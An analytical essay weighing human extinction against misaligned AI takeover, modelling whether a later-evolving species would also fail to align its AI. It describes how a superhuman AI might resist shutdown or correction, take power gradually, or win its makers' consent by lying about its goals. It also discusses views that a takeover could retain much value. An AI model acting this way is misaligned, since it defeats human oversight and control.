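# Would a civilisation that evolved after humanity also fail to align its AI?

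## Why a later species matters when comparing extinction with AI takeover

Human extinction and a takeover by artificial intelligence (AI) are both existential catastrophes, events that would permanently destroy most of what the future could have held, but they would leave very different planets behind. If a virus killed every human and spared all other animals, evolution would have several hundred million years before the Sun made Earth too hot for complex life, and another species might build a technological civilisation in that time. If humans instead built an AI system far more capable than themselves, and lost control of it as it pursued goals nobody intended, the AI would still be there afterwards. It would control the land, sunlight and raw materials, and it could decide whether any animal that began to look like a rival survived.

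Some people consider an AI takeover worse than a virus that causes human extinction, even if the takeover kills no more people, because the AI would prevent another civilisation from evolving on Earth. How much this matters depends on how likely the later species would be to keep control of its own AI. If it would probably build a superhuman system and lose control of it too, then the virus has mostly postponed a takeover, by perhaps tens or hundreds of millions of years, and much of the difference between the two outcomes disappears.

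### What alignment and takeover mean

Superhuman AI means a system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, including planning, persuasion and engineering. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. This is hard because developers of current systems do not write the goals in directly. They train a very large network of numbers by setting it tasks, scoring its output, and adjusting the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The resulting system may not pursue what the developers intended, since many different goals would have earned the same scores. For example, a system rewarded when human raters approve of its answers might end up aiming at true answers or at approval, and nobody can tell which until the raters are wrong about something.

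In a weak system, a gap like that is a minor problem, because the makers notice it and retrain the system or switch it off. A superhuman system with the wrong goal would have a reason to prevent this, since being switched off would stop it from achieving almost any goal. If it succeeded, the result would be a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control of the future. This counts as a takeover whether the makers all die or live on under the AI, because either way they no longer decide what happens next.

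Alignment in this sense is relative to an AI's makers, whoever they are, and does not guarantee good results. An AI that faithfully serves a cruel government is aligned, and so is one that faithfully serves intelligent descendants of crows, even if humans would find its projects pointless or repellent.

A "successor" is a technological civilisation of another species that evolves on Earth after humans are extinct. Human survivors who rebuild are not successors. This exclusion matters because humanity would quite likely recover even from a pandemic that killed 99% of people. The survivors would number around 80 million, more than the population of the Roman Empire, and would have modern knowledge of farming and supplies left over from the industrial world. The comparison therefore concerns rarer catastrophes that kill every human from a cause other than AI, before superhuman AI exists, and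 leave other complex life alive.

### Why a takeover would block a successor

People who take comfort in the thought that nature will outlast humanity are usually thinking of nuclear war or climate change, whose effects fade as soot settles and carbon dioxide levels fall. A misaligned AI would persist. Matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, so the AI would use the same sunlight and atoms as living things, with better technology. Humans have driven many species extinct without ill will, just by taking their habitat. On the bleakest version of the argument, the AI dismantles the planet for materials, leaving no biosphere in which anything could evolve.

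That version may be too confident. Many people value conservation, and an AI that was only somewhat misaligned could retain some trace of that value. Keeping Earth as a nature reserve would also mean giving up only a tiny fraction of what a spacefaring AI could expect to own.

Even if forests survived, a successor species would still have to reach the point where it decides its own future. An AI that had just taken the planet from one tool-using species would have an obvious motive to stop a second one from building a competitor. The argument therefore requires only that the AI lasts and stays dominant, not that it kills everything. The exception is an AI that wipes out humanity and then breaks down. That would be a catastrophe caused by AI but not a takeover, because the AI would not keep control, and evolution could continue much as it would after the virus.

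### How the argument developed

An early version compares extinction with survival. Tonn's article *Futures sustainability* (*Futures*, 2007) presents a thought experiment about whether life on Earth should bet on humans. It uses three probabilities: that humans avoid extinction and "transcend oblivion", that new intelligent life evolves if they don't, and that the new species then avoids its own extinction, given enough time. Human extinction would be the better bet only if the product of the second and third probabilities exceeded the first.

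Tonn concluded that humans offer the best chance, and the arithmetic strongly supports this. If the chance of re-evolution is 40%, for example, a later species would have to be more than two and a half times as likely to succeed as humans are to offer better overall odds. If humans' own chance is above 40%, even a later species that was certain to succeed would offer worse odds.

In a comparison of extinction with AI takeover, humans have failed either way, so the first probability drops out of the test. We then compare the product of the other two with the value of a future under a misaligned AI. The third probability had little effect on the original test but matters a great deal here, and it depends partly on whether the later species survives its own AI. If a later species is almost certain to evolve but also almost certain to lose control of its AI, the product is close to zero.

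The test also treats survival as all that matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom said in 2013 that a replacement species might not bring about what humans value, so a successor could clear all of Tonn's hurdles and still produce a future that humans have little reason to want.

Harling (2020), in *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, used the idea to rank dangers. He argued that people who worry about losing a grand future estimate the chance that an event kills all humans, when they should estimate the chance that it denies such a future to any intelligent life from Earth. In his invented example, an engineered pathogen has a 1% chance of striking in the next century and leaves other species alone, while an asteroid some 15 kilometres across has a 0.01% chance and kills every land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms. Counting humans only, the pathogen is 100 times the bigger risk. If intelligence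 fails to re-evolve in 70% of cases after the pathogen and 95% after the asteroid, the chance of losing that future is 0.7% from the pathogen and 0.0095% from the asteroid, and the ratio falls to about 74.

That correction is modest, but it is larger for AI, because Harling assumed that a system that killed off humanity would also eliminate any equally intelligent beings that evolved later. A takeover therefore gets no discount for the chance that another intelligent species evolves, while a pandemic gets a sizeable one.

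Harling also noted, in a single sentence, that the new intelligent life might succumb to the same risks. If every species that followed the pathogen lost control of its AI, his 0.7% would return to 1%, undoing the whole correction. He sketched a model that could include this possibility, in which each century brings some chance of a setback or of total failure while the planet's habitable time runs out. But he didn't estimate m, the probability that a successor suffers a misaligned takeover of its own. Tonn's third probability and Harling's caveat both involve m, and neither author tried to say what it depends on.

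By 2018, people in online discussions of AI were extending the reasoning beyond Earth. If morally valuable alien life could arise in the region an expanding AI would reach, then an expansionist AI with no moral value is much worse than nuclear self-destruction, which leaves the aliens alone. This argument doesn't require intelligent life to evolve again on Earth. But if a later species did evolve here and failed to align its AI, that AI would expand too, so humanity's extinction would only have given the aliens more time. The aliens may also be no better at alignment than humanity or its successor.

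### How likely a successor is

All this depends on r, the probability that, after human extinction, some successor arises and builds superhuman AI. Most published estimates are of something looser. The most direct one comes from *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve while Earth remains* (2022), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. At the end of October 2025, the combined forecast of 93 people was 40%. This is hard to treat as more than a considered guess, because the question closes in the year 3001 and none of the forecasters will learn whether they were right. The question also doesn't specify how humanity dies, and a forecaster who has an AI in mind should give a much lower number than one who has a virus in mind.

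Individual opinions differ widely on whether intelligence would evolve again. Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a book on existential risk, told Big Think that re-evolution offers a safety net of sorts but "it's a much smaller chance than people imagine". The same article cites the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris for nearly the opposite view. He argues that evolution tends to produce intelligence, just as it produced eyes and wings independently in unrelated lineages. The article concludes that the return of intelligence is an overwhelmingly safe bet.

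Lack of time probably wouldn't prevent another intelligent species from evolving after humanity. Ord gives complex life about 500 million more years, and scientific estimates are often longer, at around a billion. Humans appeared only about 65 million years after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. If intelligence usually takes tens of millions of years to appear in a world full of animals, it would have several chances to evolve again.

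The case for pessimism starts from an observation the physicist Brandon Carter made in 1983. Intelligent life took about four billion years to appear on Earth, and the planet will stay fit for complex life for roughly one billion more. Evolution and the ageing of stars are unrelated processes, so it would be a coincidence if they typically took about the same time. If evolution typically produced intelligence much faster than stars age, humans should have appeared earlier. Carter preferred a third possibility, that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star's lifetime allows. It would then never appear on most planets, and would appear late on the few where it did. He attributed this to one or more "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available.

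Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues turned this into a calculation in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021). They took four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language) and assumed that each happens at some constant average rate once the previous one is complete. They assumed very little about how long each transition takes, giving equal probability to every order of magnitude within very wide bounds. Then they corrected for the fact that only a planet where all four transitions happened has observers to study the question. Their result depends mostly on this correction. Four transitions fitting within Earth's lifetime would otherwise be strong evidence against very long waiting times, but observers would see a history of successes however long the expected waits were, so the evidence never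 rules them out. They conclude that the expected waiting times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

Most of that does not apply to a successor. A virus that kills only humans would leave complex cells, sex and large-brained animals in place, so evolution would have to repeat only the last step. On the same constant-rate assumption, if that step has an expected waiting time β and the planet has habitable time L left, the chance of a repeat is 1 − e^(−L/β). If L is one billion years, a repeat is practically certain when β is 100 million years. The chance falls to 63% when β is one billion years, about 10% at ten billion, and about 1% at a hundred billion. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how hard the last step was, which is disputed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe one view that recursive language needed a particular combination of mutations,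 none of them useful alone, which would make β very large. The rival view is that natural selection built language gradually, much as it built the eye.

A second calculation gives a milder result. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) assumes that life arises at one constant rate and then, at another, produces a species able to date its own fossils and forecast its planet's climate. It finds odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare, which Kipping called "a slight preference" in Live Science's *An astronomer calculated that Earth's intelligent life is probably 'rare.'* These odds are for re-running Earth's history from the beginning, so they don't directly apply to a successor, which would start from the present day.

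Kipping's model also can't simply be restarted from a point where animals with brains and hands already exist. It treats the whole evolution from microbes to intelligent life as a single event with a constant rate, so the chance of that event in the next million years is the same after four billion years of evolution as it was at the start. If the average wait were four billion years, for example, the chance would be about 20% in the 0.9 billion years that he allows for the rest of Earth's habitable life, whether the planet had such animals or only bacteria.

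Chimpanzees' head start could matter a lot. They share an ancestor with humans that lived only millions of years ago, and if a disease killed humans but spared them, they would be well placed to follow a similar course. An asteroid like Harling's would kill them too, so r depends on what killed the humans. One objection is that the chimpanzee lineage has already had those same millions of years and has not built a civilisation.

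*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests that humans may have "pulled up the ladder" behind them. Human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among the hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives), or even among primates more widely, before humans took over the niche and drove the other lineages to extinction. If that is right, the absence of a second technological species today is weak evidence of how hard it is for such intelligence to evolve, and human extinction would reopen the niche.

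The same paper offers an explanation for the lateness that impressed Carter. People need air with more than half of today's oxygen, and open fires need close to nine-tenths. The atmosphere reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history so far had passed. On this account, humans arrived late because the air had too little oxygen for them earlier. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had listed an alternative model of this general kind among the things that would overturn their result. However, Mills and colleagues do not claim to have falsified the hard steps, nor do they call *Homo sapiens* inevitable.

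If the typical wait is 400 million years once the air is good enough, the formula above gives a chance of about 71% with 500 million habitable years remaining, and over 90% with a billion. These optimistic figures depend on ignoring the correction that produces the pessimists' result. Observers would see one success in 400 million years even if the typical wait were a thousand times as long.

That disagreement is the main reason why careful people can put the chance of re-evolution near zero or near one. There has been only one case, the people judging it are its product, and more fossil dates won't settle how much to discount for that. The estimates also differ partly because they are estimates of different things. Isabelle Winder, a biologist at Bangor University, objected in Live Science that by reasonable definitions intelligence has emerged more than once among animals alive today, in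 dolphins, whales and cephalopods. She may well be right, but this barely changes r, because a successor needs metal, electricity and computers before it can lose control of AI, and an animal that lives in the sea cannot light a furnace. The 40% on Metaculus is for an intelligent civilisation, which is closer to what r requires but still doesn't have to build superhuman AI.

r and m may be positively correlated, in which case r can't be set aside as a separate input. If intelligence evolves easily, engineers can probably build it easily too. Evidence that raises the chance of a successor therefore also suggests that superhuman AI comes early in a technological civilisation's history, which would leave the successor less time to work out how to control it.

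## What would count as the same failure, and what success would be worth

A civilisation could fail to align its AI because nobody knew how. Its engineers might train a system in good faith, test it as well as they could, and still give it a goal they hadn't chosen. If the system were powerful enough to resist correction, the result would be a misaligned takeover.

A civilisation could also fail even though someone in it knew how to align AI. Two rival nations might each skip a reliable method that adds three years to the work, because each expects the other to skip it. Or one laboratory might keep the method secret while a competitor builds a powerful system without it. In both cases the AI ends up with a goal its makers didn't intend, and the result is still a misaligned takeover. But the difference in cause matters when predicting what another species would do. The engineering would probably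 be about as hard for anyone who built AI by training it. Whether the builders skip a known precaution depends more on how they compete and who has the authority to stop them.

Ignorance and haste are hard to separate in practice, because builders in a hurry are more likely to stop looking for a solution than to ignore one they already have. A rough test is whether another fifty years of unhurried research would have prevented the takeover. If so, haste was at least part of the cause.

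"Failing to align AI" can also mean that the AI obeys makers who want something bad. A dictator might build a superhuman system that keeps his family in power for a million years. That AI is aligned, so its rule is not a misaligned takeover. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, warn that human preferences are not obviously the right target for AI, given that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Another species might well have them too. A future like the dictator's lowers v, the value of a future run by a successor that aligned its AI. It should not also raise m, the probability of a misaligned takeover, because that would count the same misfortune twice.

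Giving an AI a bad aim is different from expressing an aim badly. If the makers ask their AI to end disease and it freezes everyone solid, it has done what they said but not what they meant. This is misalignment, and it becomes a takeover if nobody can stop the AI.

### Hard cases

A sudden coup by a machine with a strange goal is easy to classify as the same failure, but other cases are harder, and some shouldn't count as failures by the successor civilisation.

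**It never builds superhuman AI.** A successor might ban the technology, or never get past steam engines. It then can't suffer a misaligned takeover, but r covers only successors that build such AI, so the calculation gives its future no value. That is too harsh. How much this matters depends on whether a civilisation without such AI could spread through space and keep what it had. In 2022, one alignment researcher considered the same question for humans and gave odds of 4 to 1 that they would eventually lose out to aliens or to an AI that aliens had built. If he is right, the calculation leaves out some value, but probably not much.

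**It copies its own minds into computers first.** The copies might be superhuman in speed and number, but if they still want what the originals wanted, the same civilisation is in charge on different hardware. The danger is that their values might change. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, note that the goals of digital minds could drift fast and far, because the structure of a physical brain would no longer hold them in place. If somebody edits copies to make them better workers, and the edited copies take control with goals nobody meant to give them, that is a misaligned takeover, even though they started out as people. A whole population changing its values through centuries of argument would not count as one, since civilisations of ordinary brains do that too.

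**It loses influence gradually.** A successor's AIs might slowly take over its farms, courts and armies because they do the work better, until nothing important depends on their makers. If the AIs have goals the makers didn't intend, and the makers can't get control back, that is a takeover, even if there was no coup and no clear date when it happened.

The case is less clear if every AI faithfully serves the firm that owns it, but competition between the firms crowds out everything else anyone cares about. No single system has an unintended goal, though nobody wanted the overall result. Strictly, this is aligned AI in a badly organised society, so it lowers v and leaves m unchanged. But once AIs were designing other AIs for firms that no longer had living managers, the AIs' goals could drift far from anything an owner had intended, and the case would become a takeover.

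**The civilisation hands over power willingly.** If the makers understood the AI's goals, could have refused, and preferred its rule to their own, then they intended the outcome and it isn't a takeover, however odd the resulting future looks. But if the AI won their consent by lying about its goals, or by being extremely good at seeming lovable, it is a takeover even if the makers celebrate it, because consent won that way doesn't mean they intended the AI's real goals.

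**It dies out before it has AI.** A species might build cities and then destroy itself in a nuclear war. Another species might still develop AI later, and r is the probability that *some* successor reaches superhuman AI. With time for three technological species in a row, each with an independent 30% chance of reaching it, r would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. (The chances wouldn't be fully independent, because whatever stopped one species might stop the next.) A misaligned takeover would end the sequence, so m depends only on the first species to reach superhuman AI.

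### What a successor would do if it succeeded

If a successor keeps control of its AI, it gets what it wants, with superhuman help, across as much of space as it can reach. The value of that outcome, v, is 1 if humans would consider it as good as a future of their own, and 0 if they would consider it no better than an empty universe.

One reason to expect a high v is that humans may not be very special. If people learned that Earth had been 10% smaller throughout human evolution, they would hardly conclude that human lives were worth less. If value doesn't depend on details like that, it is hard to see why value should depend on being descended from apes rather than raccoons. A successor would also come from the same evolutionary process on the same planet and share many human genes.

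That process also tends to give social animals some motives that humans would recognise. Animals that raise a few helpless young have to care about them, and animals that live in groups benefit from something like friendship. Concern for strangers is less certain. Human ancestors depended on others outside the family, and they weren't clever enough to work out which kindnesses would benefit them. They may then have become powerful too quickly for natural selection to remove the excess generosity. A species that was better at working this out, or that took much longer to develop technology, might care only about its relatives and trading partners.

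Moral reflection could close some of the remaining gap. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future agents who care about reflection will be better at it than people are today, because they will have more intelligence and time, and perhaps machines that let one creature feel what another feels. They call two sets of preferences parallel if they agree, orthogonal if each favours things to which the other is neutral, and anti-parallel if one favours exactly what the other opposes. There are so many possible things to want that a civilisation is very unlikely to end up wanting the exact opposite of what humans would want after reflection.

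If this also holds for another species, v is probably between 0 and 1 when we count only the successor's deliberate projects. Side effects could still push it below zero. People who buy cheap chicken don't want chickens to suffer, but factory farms cause enormous suffering anyway, and a civilisation with better technology could do the same to far more animals or digital minds.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that we can only guess whether another civilisation would be more or less compassionate than humanity. But they expect the values humans would reach on reflection to depend partly on human culture and the structure of human brains, so humanity's own descendants should come closer to those values than another species would. This is a good reason to put v below 1, but it doesn't show how far below.

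Another species' values could end up very far from ours, even after long reflection, if reflection depends heavily on the values it starts from. Suppose the females of a species lay thousands of eggs and lose nearly all their young. Its philosophers might think carefully for a million years and still see nothing to regret in the death of an infant, while human philosophers might think for just as long and become more certain that it is regrettable. More intelligence wouldn't settle the disagreement if neither side was wrong about the facts.

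The alignment researcher who gave the 4 to 1 odds also ranked four possible futures from best to worst: humans with aligned superhuman AI, humans who never build it, a randomly chosen alien species with AI aligned to its own wishes, and a misaligned AI built by humans. He guessed that value falls by a large factor at each step. He thought the aliens' future would be much better than an empty universe, but suspected it would be orders of magnitude less valuable than one run by humans without superhuman AI. If the same is true of a successor, v would be a hundredth or less, and u, the value of a future run by a misaligned AI, would be lower still. He stressed that his numbers were rough and unstable.

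With a low v in that range, the successor's future could be far better than the AI's, yet both could be nearly worthless compared with what humanity had lost. Someone who accepted these figures would have a reason to prefer extinction to takeover, but would find the difference small compared with the loss from either.

However, these estimates seem too pessimistic for a successor on Earth. Part of the discount for aliens came from doubt that they would be conscious. The researcher thought that having experiences might be an accident of human evolution, and he put the odds at two or three to one against many advanced alien species having them. A successor would be related to humans, perhaps closely. Vertebrates respond to injury in ways that resemble human responses to pain, and anyone who thinks that crows and chimpanzees have experiences should expect their descendants to have them too.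 The researcher would probably raise v less than most people would on these grounds, since he warned against inferring an inner life from animals' behaviour.

Similarity to humans also carries a risk, because a species has to understand suffering before it can want to inflict it, as some humans do, rather than cause it only by accident. The worst futures run by evolved species might therefore come from the ones most like us. The researcher expected such cases to be rare, and for v to be negative, cruelty would have to dominate a whole civilisation's plans, not just appear in some of its members.

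A successor could wrong its AIs by the way it controlled them. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if AI systems merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep control of them without mistreating them. A successor might keep control only by creating and mistreating an enormous population of AI servants. But humans would face the same temptation, and v compares the successor's future with a human one, so this problem lowers v only if the successor would treat its AIs worse than humans would treat theirs.

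All of this assumes that a human-run future would be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider someone who expects human expansion into space to do more harm than good. Even that person may have reason to fear human extinction, because another species could expand into space instead. If that species' values were further from the person's own than humanity's are, the person should expect its expansion to be even worse.

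### What a misaligned AI's future would be worth

Many people who work on existential risk put u at about zero. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) groups misaligned AI takeover with human extinction as futures of roughly zero value, though for extinction this ignores the chance that a successor civilisation does well. People who put u at zero usually imagine a machine that turns galaxies into paperclips, or into some equally pointless molecular pattern, with nobody there to enjoy them.

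The argument for this picture is that evolution and training shape minds differently. Evolution favours traits that help animals survive and reproduce, which in some social animals have included love and fairness. An AI trained to perform well on tasks its developers chose could become highly competent without either. The researcher who ranked alien futures above AI futures gave this as his main reason. He was also about 90% confident that, among hundreds of unrelated superhuman AIs, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious.

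Another alignment researcher, writing in 2018, was much less sure that an unaligned AI's future would be worthless. He asked which unaligned AIs would be better to hand the universe to than taking a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If nothing evolves after the extinction, such an AI would need a u of at least 0.9. He thought some AIs could reach that, such as a simulated civilisation that had evolved much as humanity did. For unaligned AI in general, he guessed that the AI's own flourishing might recover 25% of the value lost by failing at alignment, which suggests a u of about 0.25. He said more thought could move the 25% figure to zero or above 90%.

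His doubts came partly from the comparisons people use. An AI that humans build to do useful work may have more in common with a soft-drinks company than with the child of humanity that some people imagine making strange art among the stars. An automated company could go on maximising profit long after its last customer had died.

The fullest case for a high u starts from total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. On this view, an AI's future can have value even if its goals are strange. A man's desire for an expensive watch is fairly arbitrary too, but the value lies in the satisfaction he gets from having the watch. If AIs are conscious and get what they want, their satisfaction counts in the same way.

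Supporters of this view also expect the goals to be less strange than paperclips. Developers train today's systems on huge amounts of human writing, so even a system with the wrong goals would probably have formed them from human ideas about what matters. Consciousness might also arise in any sufficiently sophisticated mind, since it seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago.

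The next step in the argument is that humans are not very good utilitarians. They keep animals in misery for meat, and they mostly want to leave wild habitats alone even if the animals there suffer. Given more wealth, they might spend most of it on themselves and their families. An AI wouldn't have to be especially benevolent to do as well. The conclusion is that alignment might make little difference to total well-being in the long run, which would put u near 1. People who argue this way can still strongly favour alignment for the sake of those alive today, whom a misaligned AI might kill.

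Critics reply that an AI can deserve kindness and still want worthless things. If it is conscious, people shouldn't torture it. But nearly all the value of its future would depend on what it did with billions of galaxies, and its own pleasure in making paperclips would add very little to that value.

They also disagree about where the value in a good future would come from. In the case for a high u, well-being is largely a by-product of producing and consuming things, and there is no strong reason to expect aligned AIs to produce more of it than misaligned ones. Critics expect most of the value to come from people who deliberately try to create good lives. Satisfying selfish wants would take only a small fraction of the resources of whole galaxies, so even a mostly selfish humanity might leave vast resources for the projects it came to value on reflection. If nobody is aiming at well-being,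 it would be surprising to get much of it.

This seems the strongest reply. It doesn't depend on AIs being unconscious, and it explains why a modest difference in goals could make a huge difference in value. The point about human writing is a weaker defence than it looks, because an AI can understand kindness without being kind. Supporters of a high u accept this, and claim only that human ideas make purely random goals less likely.

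A further reply is that alignment keeps more options open. An aligned civilisation can create strange digital minds if it later decides that the universe should belong to them, whereas an AI takeover is permanent. The counter-argument is that this only helps if humans would choose well, and a utilitarian has no special reason to trust human choices over an AI's. That is a fair objection to treating delay as neutral, but it doesn't show that an AI nobody chose would do better.

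If training on human writing does raise u, using a single number for both civilisations becomes a problem. A human-built AI would have learned from human books and might keep some trace of human values even after taking over, whereas an AI built by the descendants of raccoons would have learned from their writing. By human standards, a takeover by the human-built AI might then be somewhat less bad.

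It is also possible that u is negative. Pain evolved because it helps control behaviour, and an AI that needed huge numbers of robots or simulated minds might use it for the same reason, out of indifference rather than cruelty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most of the expected disvalue in the future plausibly comes from indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI. Some people worry most about near misses, such as an AI that wanted humans to exist but didn't care whether they were happy. Even then the outcome is hard to predict, because the easiest way to preserve humans might be to keep them unconscious.

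Suffering on this scale may be unlikely. A mind that can foresee the results of its actions may have little need for pain, and people pursuing a goal usually work better without it. Suffering may also require a kind of self-awareness that most software workers would lack. But nobody knows what suffering requires, and a small chance of it across billions of galaxies could outweigh a large chance of harmless paperclips. If u is well below zero, a successor that lost control of its AI would make the universe worse than if nothing had evolved after humanity.

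## How the successor's odds change the comparison

Human extinction could lead to three kinds of future. With probability 1 − r, no successor ever builds superhuman AI, and the future is worth 0. With probability r(1 − m), a successor builds it and keeps control, so the future is worth v. With probability rm, the successor builds it and loses control, and the future is worth u. Weighting each value by its probability and adding them up gives the expected value of extinction:

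r[(1 − m)v + mu]

A takeover by human-built AI is worth u. Extinction's advantage over takeover is therefore:

r[(1 − m)v + mu] − u

If the result is positive, extinction is the lesser loss, and if it is negative, takeover is. The formula and the worked figures below are original illustrations of how much the result depends on m, rather than published estimates. They give a successor's misaligned AI the same value as a human-built one, which is doubtful but keeps the first calculation simple.

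Rearranging the formula makes it easier to read:

r(1 − m)(v − u) − (1 − r)u

The first part is the possible gain from extinction, which is some chance of a future worth v instead of u. The second part is the possible loss, because a successor may never evolve, in which case the universe gets nothing instead of the u that the AI would have produced. The case in which a successor loses control of its AI drops out because the universe ends up with a misaligned AI either way.

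### A worked example

Suppose r is 0.4, in line with the Metaculus forecast, and v is 0.5, meaning a successor's future would be half as good as a human one. Extinction's advantage then depends on m and u as follows.

| | u = 0 | u = 0.05 | u = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.132 | 0.228 |
| m = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| m = 0.9 | 0.02 | −0.012 | 0.052 |

If the AI's future is worthless, extinction is always at least as good as takeover, because only extinction leaves a chance of a good future. Its advantage shrinks steadily from 0.18 to 0.02 as m rises, and reaches zero only if the successor is certain to fail.

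A slightly valuable AI future changes this. When u is 0.05 and m is 0.9, there is only a 4% chance that a successor arises and keeps control, and success would improve the future by 0.45, so the chance is worth 0.018. Against that, there is a 60% chance that no successor gets that far and the 0.05 is lost, which costs 0.03. Takeover comes out ahead by 0.012. The two outcomes are equally bad when

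m = (rv − u) / (r(v − u))

which is about 0.83 here. Someone who thinks a successor is more likely than that to lose control should prefer takeover, on these numbers.

If u is negative, extinction stays better whatever m is, because even if any successor were certain to lose control of its AI, there is a 60% chance that none would evolve. But with u at −0.05, the expected value of extinction falls below zero once m passes about 0.91, so it would be better if intelligent life had no chance of evolving again.

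The threshold is quite sensitive to u. If u is greater than rv, which is 0.2 in this example, takeover is the lesser loss even if the successor is certain to align its AI. The alignment researcher's 2018 guess suggested a u of about 0.25, which meets this condition. If v is only a hundredth, as the more pessimistic researcher's ranking implied, any u above 0.004 is enough. So estimating m alone can't settle the comparison, and a small disagreement about whether misaligned AIs would create anything of value can matter more than a large one about m.

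### How much worse takeover is

The sign of the advantage shows which outcome is worse, but people deciding where to put their effort also need to know how much worse it is. Compared with a human-run future, takeover with u at zero loses all the value, while extinction in the example loses 0.82 of it when m is 0.1 and 0.98 when m is 0.9. Takeover is about 1.2 times as bad as extinction in the first case and almost exactly as bad in the second.

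The online essay *Not all x risk is the same* reached a much larger ratio. Its author guessed that another species would match human intelligence within half a billion years and would then produce 0.7 times as much value per year as humans. On these guesses, human extinction alone would lose 30 units of value, while a catastrophe that also sterilised the rest of the reachable universe would lose 100. Preventing the second would therefore be about three times as important for the same reduction in probability.

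But the calculation assumes that the later species is certain to arise and always keeps control of its own AI. If it lost control half the time, the loss from extinction would be about 65 units and the ratio would fall to 1.5. If r were also 0.4, the loss would be 86 units and the ratio would be less than 1.2.

Preventing a deadly pandemic doesn't secure a human-run future, because humanity still has to build superhuman AI and might lose control of it. Suppose u is zero and humans and successors both have a 50% chance of a takeover. Preventing extinction then raises expected value from 0.10 to 0.50, a gain of 0.40, while turning a certain takeover into successful alignment gains 1. If both chances are 90%, preventing extinction gains only 0.08. So if the same causes would make both species lose control of their AI, extinction and takeover are almost equally bad, but working on alignment looks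 better relative to preventing pandemics, because humanity would still face a 90% chance of a takeover after surviving the pandemic.

### Different AIs, and odds that move together

The two AIs may not be worth the same. If traces of human values made a human-built AI worth 0.05 while a successor's AI was worth nothing, the threshold for m would fall from 0.83 to 0.75, because a successor that failed to align its AI would no longer produce that small amount of value.

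If human-built AI is worth 0 and the successor's is worth −0.05, extinction becomes the worse outcome once m passes about 0.91. The rule that extinction is always better than a worthless AI future therefore holds only if the successor's AI would be no worse.

The formula also gives the wrong answer if we use average values of r and m when the two are correlated. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, intelligence is easy to evolve and hard to control, with r at 0.7 and m at 0.8. In the second, it is hard to evolve and easier to control, with r at 0.1 and m at 0.2. The averages are 0.4 and 0.5, which suggest a 20% chance that a successor arises and keeps control. The actual chance is 14% in the first case and 8% in the second, or 11% overall. It is lower because a successor is more likely to arise in the case where it is more likely to fail. With u at zero, this reduces extinction's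 advantage from 0.10 to 0.055.

If r is tiny, m hardly matters, so the comparison barely depends on how well a successor would handle AI. With r at 0.02 and u at 0.05, takeover is the smaller loss by 0.041 if m is 0.1 and by 0.048 if m is 0.9. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen found it reasonably plausible that evolution would be unlikely to produce a cumulative technological culture like humanity's again, which would make r small.

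### The cost of starting late

A successor would start much later than a human-built AI, and it could reach fewer galaxies because the expansion of space is accelerating. Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away, a region containing about 20 billion galaxies. The radius of that region shrinks by about one light year each year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the region loses roughly three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume, or about three galaxies, each year. This fits Ord's rounded figure of one part in 5 billion.

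These losses add up slowly. Ord puts them at 0.2% after 10 million years, 2% after 100 million and 20% after a billion. The percentages barely change for spacecraft at any speed from 2% of the speed of light upwards, because slower travel shrinks the reachable region by the same factor at every date. The estimates depend on the standard model of cosmology being right about the universe's accelerating expansion.

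A delay reduces the value of the successor's future whether or not it keeps control of its AI, but doesn't change the value of an immediate takeover by human-built AI. In the example with m at 0.5 and u at zero, extinction's advantage falls from 0.10 to 0.098 after a delay of 100 million years, and to 0.08 after a billion. If u is 0.05, a delay of 100 million years barely changes the threshold for m, while a billion-year delay lowers it from 0.83 to about 0.76.

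*Not all x risk is the same* ignored the shrinking region and counted only the successor's lost time, half a billion years out of a guessed 100 billion, or 0.5%. Ord's figures imply a loss of nearly 10% for the same delay. Even that is small compared with the uncertainty about m. A delay of a hundred million years causes the same loss as a fall in the successor's chance of keeping control from 50% to 49%, and nobody can estimate that chance to within a percentage point. Ord's *The precipice* (2020) similarly argues that humanity loses too small a fraction each year to justify a rush into space.

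### More than one turn

The probability r covers every species that might develop a civilisation after humanity and before Earth becomes uninhabitable. This is easy to forget when guessing r, and forgetting it can reverse the comparison.

If r is 0.4 for a single turn and turns are independent, a second turn raises it to 0.64. This gives extinction an advantage of about 0.011 in the case where takeover had come out ahead, with u at 0.05 and m at 0.9. As r approaches 1, the advantage approaches (1 − m)(v − u), which is positive if v is greater than u and failure is not certain. A slightly valuable takeover is therefore preferable only if there is a real chance that no civilisation would ever follow humanity.

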